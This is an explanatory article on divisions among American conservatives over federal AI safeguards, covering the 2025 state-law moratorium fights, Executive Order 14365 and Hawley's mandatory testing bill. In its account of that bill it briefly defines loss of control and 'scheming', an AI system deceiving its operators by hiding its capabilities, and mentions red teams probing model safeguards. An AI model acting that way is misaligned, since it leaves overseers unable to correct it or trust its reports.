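# Conservative support for federal AI safeguards in the United States

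## Who on the American right wants AI rules, and who does not

American conservatives have argued since 2025 about whether the federal government should set binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Congress has passed narrow statutes that touch AI, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 against nonconsensual intimate images, but no general law on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. State legislatures have been more active, considering over 1,200 AI-related proposals in 2025 and passing more than 180, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. President Donald Trump's administration favors light regulation and a single national standard, and most Republicans in Congress have leaned the same way. But a growing part of the right wants legally binding safeguards to reduce harm from AI, such as testing, reporting duties, age limits and liability.

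### Three camps

Luke Nicastro's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative in August 2026, sorts the right into skeptics, techno-optimists and a large, persuadable middle. The boundaries are loose, and people within one camp often disagree. The scheme is still useful because it separates conservatives with firm views on AI from the middle, which has most of the votes.

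The skeptics come largely from two overlapping groups, social conservatives and the populist right. Social conservatives care most about family, children, religion and community. Populists put workers and national sovereignty first and distrust large companies and elites. Both groups expect rapid AI deployment to do more harm than good by eliminating jobs, rebuilding the economy around Big Tech, and hurting children and local communities. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent populist among the skeptics, but more conventional Republicans, such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, have voiced the same concerns. Many skeptics draw on Christian social thought and welcomed the Pope's encyclical on technology, *Magnifica humanitas*. Others are thinking of the factory closures of the 1980s and later. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, warns of "technofeudalism",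 in which rich technology owners rule over everyone else.

The skeptics' legislative goals are less settled than their fears. They usually propose limiting minors' access to chatbots and restricting data center construction. They are vaguer about jobs, because protecting workers from automation means interfering with business in ways that make Republicans uneasy. The August account hardly mentions loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. That risk is central to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), which appeared in September after an employee of the AI company Anthropic resigned over the danger of human extinction and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

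Techno-optimists see the same technology as a source of medical cures, cheap energy and faster growth. Their base is the tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials who want rapid AI development. The American Conservative names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, and calls Dean Ball, who left the administration and now works at OpenAI, probably the camp's most eloquent spokesman. Techno-optimists want heavy investment in AI infrastructure, light regulation and a federal law to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Much of their argument is that if the United States and China are racing for the most advanced AI, any American restraint may give China the lead. This camp is the smallest but also the most powerful, because of its money and its access to the White House.

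City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, published an essay defending AI on conservative cultural grounds. The essay argued that AI can give homeschooling parents tailored lessons in classical subjects and weaken Hollywood's hold on culture by making video cheaper to produce. It also urged the technology industry to accept reasonable legal guardrails, so support for AI on the right does not always mean opposition to every rule.

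Most elected Republicans belong to the middle camp. Like the Chamber of Commerce, they are pro-business and wary of regulation but willing to hear complaints about technology. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is in this camp because he tries to balance competing interests, while many of his colleagues are there because they have not thought much about AI. The middle usually votes with the techno-optimists and offers the skeptics minor concessions. On data centers, for example, its members will ask operators to pay more for electricity and praise local control, but they decline to back the stricter bills. Because few of them hold strong convictions about AI, both of the other camps have reason to court them.

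*AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a debate between the two committed camps at a September event for the new right. The investor Joe Lonsdale faced the writer Joe Allen, who told a hard-right crowd that a data center was an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants". Allen was using immigration, the populists' strongest issue, to explain AI, which is less familiar.

Other writers divide the right differently. The City Journal essay divides it into only two camps, a tech right and a populist right, and compares them to the libertarians and traditionalists whom the political theorist Frank Meyer tried to unite in the 1960s. In WORLD's *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, Brad Littlejohn, then at the think tank American Compass, set social conservatives against "techno-libertarians". On this account, the two sides disagree about what innovation is for. A two-way division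 describes that disagreement well but is less useful for counting votes, because it leaves out Republicans who have not chosen a side. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorted all of American AI politics into six groups, largely by tracing their money, and listed the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the tech right. The American Conservative, however, describes the Alliance as a socially conservative policy group, with Littlejohn among its advisers, so labels like these need checking against the policies a group asks for.

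### Libertarians, China hawks and the Foundation for American Innovation

Libertarians oppose most AI regulation, which puts them near the techno-optimists, but they also distrust executive power. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress for regulating lightly and contrasted them with the "heavy-handed" plan of Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It also objected to the recommended age checks on privacy and free speech grounds, and called it hypocritical for an administration in a dispute with Anthropic to ask Congress to forbid government pressure on AI companies. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. Libertarians worry about how later administrations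 might use that power, which tech investors with allies in office may find convenient.

China hawks are hard to classify for another reason. They agree that the United States must beat China, and many of them like AI, but they think Washington should restrict what American chipmakers sell. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favor selling advanced chips to Chinese customers. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, both friendly to AI in other respects, oppose this. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith complained that the administration had not carried out its stated policy of denying China advanced computing power. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversary nations, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Lawfare reported that a Republican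 committee chairman led the effort and the White House AI czar criticized it.

Skeptics can join the hawks on chip curbs without sharing their enthusiasm for AI. Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, backed several chip bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (2026). *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in August it joined American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation in asking House leaders to keep three such measures in the annual defense bill. The Foundation for American Innovation doesn't fit neatly into one camp. It views AI positively overall, but it has become one of Washington's most influential AI policy groups partly because it can speak to the worries of all three camps.

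### Preemption

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its supporters mainly argue that innovation will suffer if companies face many conflicting state rules. Littlejohn, writing in WORLD, described three further arguments that conservatives make. Fifty different sets of rules could slow the country in its race with China, perhaps only federal regulators can handle such a complex technology, and California and New York, if left alone, tend to set rules that other states end up following. Conservative critics of preemption appeal to states' rights and fear that a broadly worded law would also override child-protection laws, including state age checks for pornography sites.

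Much depends on what replaces the state laws. The state-law moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years without supplying any federal rules, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The White House's March 2026 recommendations would preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" but spare those on child protection, fraud, consumer protection and zoning. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It pairs new federal duties for AI companies with a preemption clause that would last three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

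Conservatives' views on preemption do not reliably predict their views on regulation. Littlejohn, a skeptic of preemption, saw a good case for regulating AI federally. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Free-market writers also disagree. The R Street Institute wants Congress to lead. Nabil (2025), in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, granted that the patchwork of state laws was a problem but thought the administration's plan went well beyond it, into fields that states have long governed. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* described a national regulatory framework run by federal agencies as the greater danger.

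### Kinds of safeguard

"AI regulation" can mean anything from requiring a company to publish a form to banning it from building a system. A conservative who supports one kind of rule may think another would be ruinous.

The draft Great American AI Act would impose transparency duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers could still release any model they chose, but they would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Obernolte and Trahan later built on the draft in their FRONTIER Act, which an opinion article in Fortune (2026) described as a framework for transparency, oversight and incident reporting.

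Pre-deployment testing goes further by checking the model itself for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, before it is released or put to use. Hawley's AI Risk Evaluation Act would make federal testing mandatory.

The group Humans First has demanded government approval, which would require a public authority's consent before a company may release a model. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, raised a libertarian objection that questioned why officials should measure catastrophic risk better if AI companies themselves struggle to do it. The objection applies most strongly to approval rules, because an official who must approve or reject a model needs some standard of what is safe enough, while one who only receives accident reports does not.

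Liability works through the courts, usually after harm has occurred. A family that believes a chatbot injured its child might sue the maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives other companies a reason to be careful. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, suggested that existing law, particularly product liability, might be a likelier restraint than a federally mandated pause.

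In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, both on the left, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence here means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although Trump ordered federal agencies that same month to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), written by two free-market critics and published by the R Street Institute, calls the bill one of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation.

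### Bills, orders and promises

A bill becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. Once enacted, it can impose duties on private companies and preempt state law, and only another statute or a court can undo it.

An executive order is quicker than a statute but weaker. It directs federal agencies using powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes, and a later order can cancel it, as Trump canceled President Joe Biden's AI safety order in January 2025. Trump's own order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding, but it did not repeal those laws. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported the privacy group's position that no president or agency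 can repeal them. Jung (2026), who starts from very different politics, also concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

Voluntary agreements depend on companies remaining willing to follow them. In 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems for security before release. An executive order that Trump issued in June 2026 similarly lets developers choose whether to give the government up to thirty days of exclusive access to a new model before wider release.

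### Who holds power in December 2026

Trump, who has called AI risk a hoax, remains president until January 2029. Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027, when Democrats take over with a large House majority and 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) reports the House count as of November 22, and NBC News estimates a final split of 259 to 176.

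These majorities are too small for Democrats to make law without Republican votes. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* calculates how many they need. Ending a filibuster, which the Senate minority can use to prevent a vote, normally takes 60 senators, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted.

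Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to push any successful AI law toward light-touch regulation. That follows if Trump keeps his position and Republicans continue to support him. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, said a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators could attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the political center. She was speaking about legislation generally, so it is a guess whether AI bills would follow this pattern. Casey Burgat of George Washington University saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking of any kind.

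Some Republicans already work with Democrats on AI safety. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, for example, is starting a House caucus on the issue with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving the House, distrusts efforts to regulate AI because, like many populists, he worries about regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. He complains that technology executives write the laws and fund the politicians who pass them. The new Democratic committee chairs can at least question those executives, since hearings and subpoenas require neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature.

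## The 2025 fights over blocking state AI laws

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to have Congress stop states from enforcing AI laws, first in the budget bill and then in the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, in large part because other Republicans fought them. In December, Trump turned to an executive order instead.

### The House moratorium

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested a pause on state AI laws. Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in spring 2025, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee then put it into the budget package Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* in The Verge.

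Section 43201 of *H.R. 1*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in May, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as almost any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that yields a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That definition could cover software for screening tenants or job applicants as well as chatbots. The bill exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to adopt, as long as they put no special requirements on the technology.

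Opposition grew only after the House had voted, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then a close Trump ally, had voted for the bill. On June 3 she admitted that she had not known it contained the moratorium, which she called a violation of states' rights, and threatened to vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the moratorium still in it. House Republicans had so few votes to spare that their leaders could not ignore her.

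### Patchwork and China

Supporters of the moratorium mostly objected to a patchwork of state laws and its cost to small companies. Cruz's staff gathered their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. A startup group complained of having to comply with many state regimes "on a paper-thin budget". The Chamber of Commerce expected small businesses to suffer most, and the Club for Growth, a free-market campaign group, singled out California and Colorado as states that might regulate AI to death. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thought the country did need AI regulation, but he wanted it to be consistent and grounded in evidence, and saw a temporary pause as the best way to achieve that.

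Supporters of the provision also cited competition with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it would let American companies build technology for the military and critical industries without interference from "anti-innovation politicians", according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws*. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and marketing chief of an AI startup, warned that California and New York would hand the future to "Communist China". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

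Conservative opponents rarely disputed the goal of beating China. "I just think we have different prescriptions for doing so," Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told AP. Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, pointed out that many other industries already cope with rules that differ from state to state.

The patchwork argument is a good reason to replace state rules with a federal rule, but a weaker reason for this moratorium, which set no deadline for Congress to write one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected on this ground in an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, so the industry was not united either.

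### States' rights

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium. They endorsed the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to support a provision that would take away states' power to protect their citizens. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general, 40 by most accounts and 37 by some, also objected.

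State officials' concerns were often practical. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed AI laws to protect children and then adjourned. It meets every two years, so if Congress suspended those laws, Texas could not respond until the next session. Paxton said she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had her own state's ELVIS Act to defend, a 2024 law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, also cited an Arkansas law on sexually explicit AI images and a North Dakota law against stalking people with robots and drones. She described the states as places where different approaches could be tried until Congress chose among the best of them.

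Defenders of the moratorium replied that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. They were probably right about the law, and Blackburn herself wrote that Congress could eventually override the states. She objected to doing so before Congress had passed its own protections. Defending Tennessee's right to regulate AI also had a drawback that conservatives seldom mentioned, since it meant equally defending California's.

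Family groups focused on children. The Institute for Family Studies, whose polling found that more Trump voters opposed the moratorium than supported it, warned that it would sweep away state laws against pornographic deepfakes, including those depicting children. This overstated the effect of the bill the House passed, whose exception for criminal penalties would have preserved laws that make such images a crime. Civil laws that let victims sue were at greater risk. In *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Tutor (2025) called state child-protection measures the most promising online reforms in the country.

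### "AI amnesty"

The other main argument was that the technology industry did not deserve a favor after the way it had treated conservatives. Many conservatives believe that social media companies silenced them during the COVID-19 pandemic and around elections, and they remember that Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the advocacy group Article III Project, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".

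Republican voters knew the word "amnesty" from years of argument over illegal immigration, and it made an obscure budget provision sound like a betrayal. The term was imprecise, since an amnesty forgives past offenses, while the moratorium would have suspended state rules on future conduct and left federal law in place.

Davis also said that the bill would leave AI companies free to ignore laws that Florida and Texas had passed to make it harder for platforms to censor conservatives. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, included this complaint in a collection of conservative objections. The House text gives Davis's claim some support, because platforms use software to classify posts and decide which to remove, and that software could well count as an automated decision system. Conservatives with no interest in chatbots or advanced models could therefore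 still have a reason to fight the bill.

The Heritage Foundation made both arguments. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Heritage warned that the House version would override state efforts to curb the "worst abuses" of Big Tech with no federal safeguards to replace them, and would undermine the constitutional role of state legislatures. Cochrane (2025) made Heritage's case at greater length on June 9 in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*.

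Heritage Action, Heritage's lobbying arm, nevertheless urged House members to pass the budget bill and promised to score them on the vote in *“YES” On The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). It issued this endorsement on July 3, two days after the Senate had removed the moratorium, which explains the apparent contradiction. Heritage Action based its support on taxes, border security and spending.

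### The Senate ties the pause to broadband money

Republicans were trying to pass the bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster and so needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget from reconciliation bills, so a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would have had trouble qualifying.

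Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His text, released on June 5, offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the federal broadband program known as BEAD, but only to states that paused their AI regulations, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). On paper this was much weaker than the House version, because a state could keep its laws by giving up the grant.

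Opponents suspected that far more money was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a loophole endangered all $42 billion in the broadband program. On the right, Cochrane and Fitzhenry argued that the Commerce Department could use the text to withdraw broadband money it had already promised to states (*Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, 2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions satisfy the rules, reopened her review. On June 27 she allowed the provision on the condition that it applied only to the $500 million and clearly left the $42 billion alone (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Steve Bannon said afterward that Cruz would have made conservative states choose between protecting their citizens and getting rural internet. His charge fits the disputed draft better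 than the terms of the parliamentarian's ruling.

By then the moratorium was already in trouble. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Republican senators Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as its most ardent opponents. Most of the 47 Democrats also seemed ready to strike it, and if all 47 had joined the four Republicans, they would have had 51 votes. Blackburn sent the majority leader a letter of protest, which Hawley also signed. On Bannon's program, *War Room*, Hawley promised that senators would remove the moratorium on the floor if the leadership did not take it out.

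### The deal and its collapse

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and was supposed to exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or image. Politico reported that Blackburn hoped, among other things, that Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act. With her support, the moratorium seemed likely to pass.

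That night two lawyers at LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis of the new wording, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). They found that the text listed the laws Blackburn cared about as examples of exempt laws, but also said an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI imitations, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. On the most natural reading, then, the compromise failed to protect the law it was written to protect. Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that a court might read the clause differently, but they expected companies to sue over it anyway.

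Davis called Bannon at about eight on Monday morning and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. He told Bannon the compromise was worse than the original. Davis and other guests spent hours urging viewers to contact their senators, and Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon called Blackburn and told her his audience would back her if she dropped the deal. Around six that evening, he announced on air that she had dropped it. Two hours later Blackburn confirmed this, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At nine she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the moratorium, and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, soon joined them.

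Both sides were waiting for Trump to take a position. Cruz said Trump had told him on Monday night that the compromise was "a terrific agreement", according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. Davis said he had been texting Trump to ask him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks and Lutnick. Lobbyists heard that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but he did not. At about 4 a.m., the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against. On July 4, Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium.

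### Did Bannon and Davis decide it?

Bannon compared the vote to the first battles of the American Revolution and took much of the credit, and some people with no reason to flatter him agreed that he deserved it. Nguyen reported that Republican staff members and conservative technology lobbyists who were counting votes that night attributed the result entirely to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, said events had gone basically as the two men described them. Bannon also knew about Blackburn's reversal before she made it public, so he had clearly been in touch with her.

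But most of the details come from Bannon and Davis themselves, and a Blackburn spokesperson denied that Bannon had talked her out of the compromise. Blackburn herself cited "problems with the language". This matches the LawAI analysis, which advocacy groups had been sending to Senate leaders all Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. That article gives much of the credit to AI safety and consumer groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. A TIME profile by Chow (2025), *Marsha Blackburn*, instead stresses criticism from children's online safety campaigners.

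These explanations are compatible. A senator who has just announced a deal needs a reason to abandon it, which the lawyers supplied, and some assurance that her voters will forgive her, which Bannon could offer. The telephone campaign on its own looks less impressive, since 9,000 contacts across the Senate come to about 90 per senator.

The wider opposition did not depend on Bannon and Davis either. Four Republican senators were against the moratorium before Davis called on Monday, and governors, attorneys general and Heritage had been lobbying the others for weeks. The two men probably helped break a compromise that would otherwise have saved the provision. They may have done more by encouraging Trump's silence, because many Republicans would have struggled to vote against his express wishes. Only Trump knows whether Davis's messages affected him. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals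 for tech policy* (2025) noted that he never took a specific public position on the ban.

The margin is also a misleading measure of what senators believed. Once Blackburn and Collins sided with the Democrats, the moratorium was going to fail, and its supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote for an unpopular cause. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes the moratorium, conceded that the proposal failed because of how Cruz had reshaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because nearly all senators rejected the idea. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee behind the original text, promised within days to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

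### The defense bill

Supporters made their next attempt in November, when they tried to attach a moratorium to the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so supporters of other measures often try to add them to it when they might not pass alone. Trump got involved more openly this time. He threatened to sue states that passed their own AI laws and to cut their federal funding, according to an opinion article in UnHerd (2025). The article listed Hawley, Paul, Bannon, Sanders and DeSantis among the opponents, along with Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat.

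Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill. Conservative opponents had therefore held out against a direct request from the president, which they had not faced in July.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order sets a goal of a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress enacts one, commits his administration to acting against the "most onerous" state laws.

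The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of onerous laws. It had to include at least those that make AI models alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order also required other agencies to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money.

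The order revived the method the Senate had rejected in July, potentially on a larger scale. Cruz's condition covered a single $500 million fund, while the order could affect grants across the government. But Cruz's condition would have been harder for a state to challenge in court because it would have been a statute.

The order also directed two regulators to look for federal rules that might displace state ones. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The order cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of a harmful state law, on the grounds that it pushed ideological bias into AI. That complaint could appeal to conservatives who remembered the platforms' moderation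 policies, so the administration was in effect competing with Davis for the support of people with the same grievance.

The order's exemptions apply only to the legislation it proposes. It directed two White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override lawful state rules on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or the state's own purchase and use of AI. The order names protecting children as a goal, but it does not exempt child-safety laws from the task force's lawsuits or from the funding conditions.

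A few days before the signing, when Trump announced that an order was coming, DeSantis wrote on X that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. He said Congress could in theory, but it had offered no coherent set of rules and had only tried to impose a ten-year block on state laws, which he too called an "AI amnesty". The dispute had changed little since the summer. Hawley and the other Republicans who had fought the moratorium in Congress had objected to blocking state laws without a federal substitute, and the order did not provide one either.

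### Defending the states without asking for federal rules

Several opponents of the moratorium did not support federal safeguards. Ron Johnson, one of the four Republican senators who fought it earliest, said that Washington should not set a federal standard for now. "Let the states experiment," he said. He might find a strong federal safety law as unwelcome as the moratorium. John Cornyn of Texas worried about how the moratorium would affect his state's new AI law, but he doubted that Congress could write rules that would keep up with the technology.

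Others wanted limited federal action. Paxton told AP that she favored a federal law that set clear guardrails on national security and interstate commerce and left states free to handle matters affecting their own residents. Blackburn was willing to let federal law override state laws once Congress had acted on children's safety, artists' likenesses and privacy, and she later wrote her own national AI bill. Davis objected to preemption without rules. He later welcomed a federal framework under discussion as a sign that companies could not have preemption without enforceable safeguards, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*.

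Concern about the most advanced models played a smaller part. Most of the Republicans who influenced votes talked about deepfakes, musicians, censorship and states' rights, though Greene did write that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit led by the Texas strategist Brendan Steinhauser, planned advertisements on Newsmax and Fox News streaming to remind conservatives of past warnings, including one from Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue".

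Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety, guessed from this that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise lends this speculation some weight. The deal did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. Blackburn accepted those terms on Sunday, and her stated reasons for rejecting them on Monday were about children, creators and conservatives.

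## Josh Hawley's bill for mandatory federal testing

Hawley helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025. By the end of September, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has only five sections, and some press accounts made it sound stricter than it is.

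### Who would have to take part

The act applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 100 trillion trillion. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that mark in about 29 days. Such a threshold is easy to check, but a company with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model without exceeding it. The energy secretary may propose a new definition of the covered systems, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.

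Anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use counts as a developer. So the act might also cover a startup that heavily retrained another company's large model.

The bill would require developers to participate in the testing program and to give the secretary, on request, the materials needed to run it. These may include the model's code, training data, weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and design details. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Deploying means giving people outside the company access, whether by selling a service or by publishing the model for anyone to download.

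### No pass mark

Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met required safety criteria. The bill contains no such criteria. After testing, the department gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that has cooperated may release the model no matter how serious those risks are. The bill therefore requires pre-deployment testing but not the government approval that Humans First later demanded. However, the bill does not define "participate", so the department might decide that participating includes waiting for the tests to finish, for which the bill sets no deadline.

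Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, and sells access to it for 30 days without joining the program. The act sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of violation and no maximum, so the company would owe at least $30 million. It would have broken both the duty to participate and the ban on deployment, and if a court counted these violations separately, the minimum would be $60 million.

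The minimum fine is the same for companies of every size. Over 30 days it would total $30 million, which is nearly three-quarters of a month's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, but less than 1 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. A very large company might choose to pay the minimum rather than comply, so the act's effect on the companies Hawley most distrusts would depend on courts imposing much larger fines.

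### What the Energy Department would look for

The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its testers would run classified evaluations and try to break through each model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated attacker. Independent experts would also assess the models where feasible. Choosing the Energy Department over CAISI makes some sense for classified work, since the department already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

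Testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it, for example by hiding what it can do. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

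Some of these risks would be much easier to test for than others. A red team can find out whether a model will help someone attack a power station, but no laboratory test can show whether it will erode the labor market, because that depends on how employers use it. The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which covers a chatbot that answers in French when a user asks for English. Testers would have to separate trivial failures from dangerous ones with little guidance from the bill.

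The department must also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The department must develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to put any of these proposals into effect. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

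### Hawley's reasons

Hawley explained his thinking at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on September 4, 2025, a few weeks before he introduced the bill. He began by comparing technology executives who hope to escape death to Gilgamesh, the king of Mesopotamian legend who hunts for a plant that restores youth. He called the executives' outlook transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. In his view, it cannot coexist with a republic founded on the worth of the common man.

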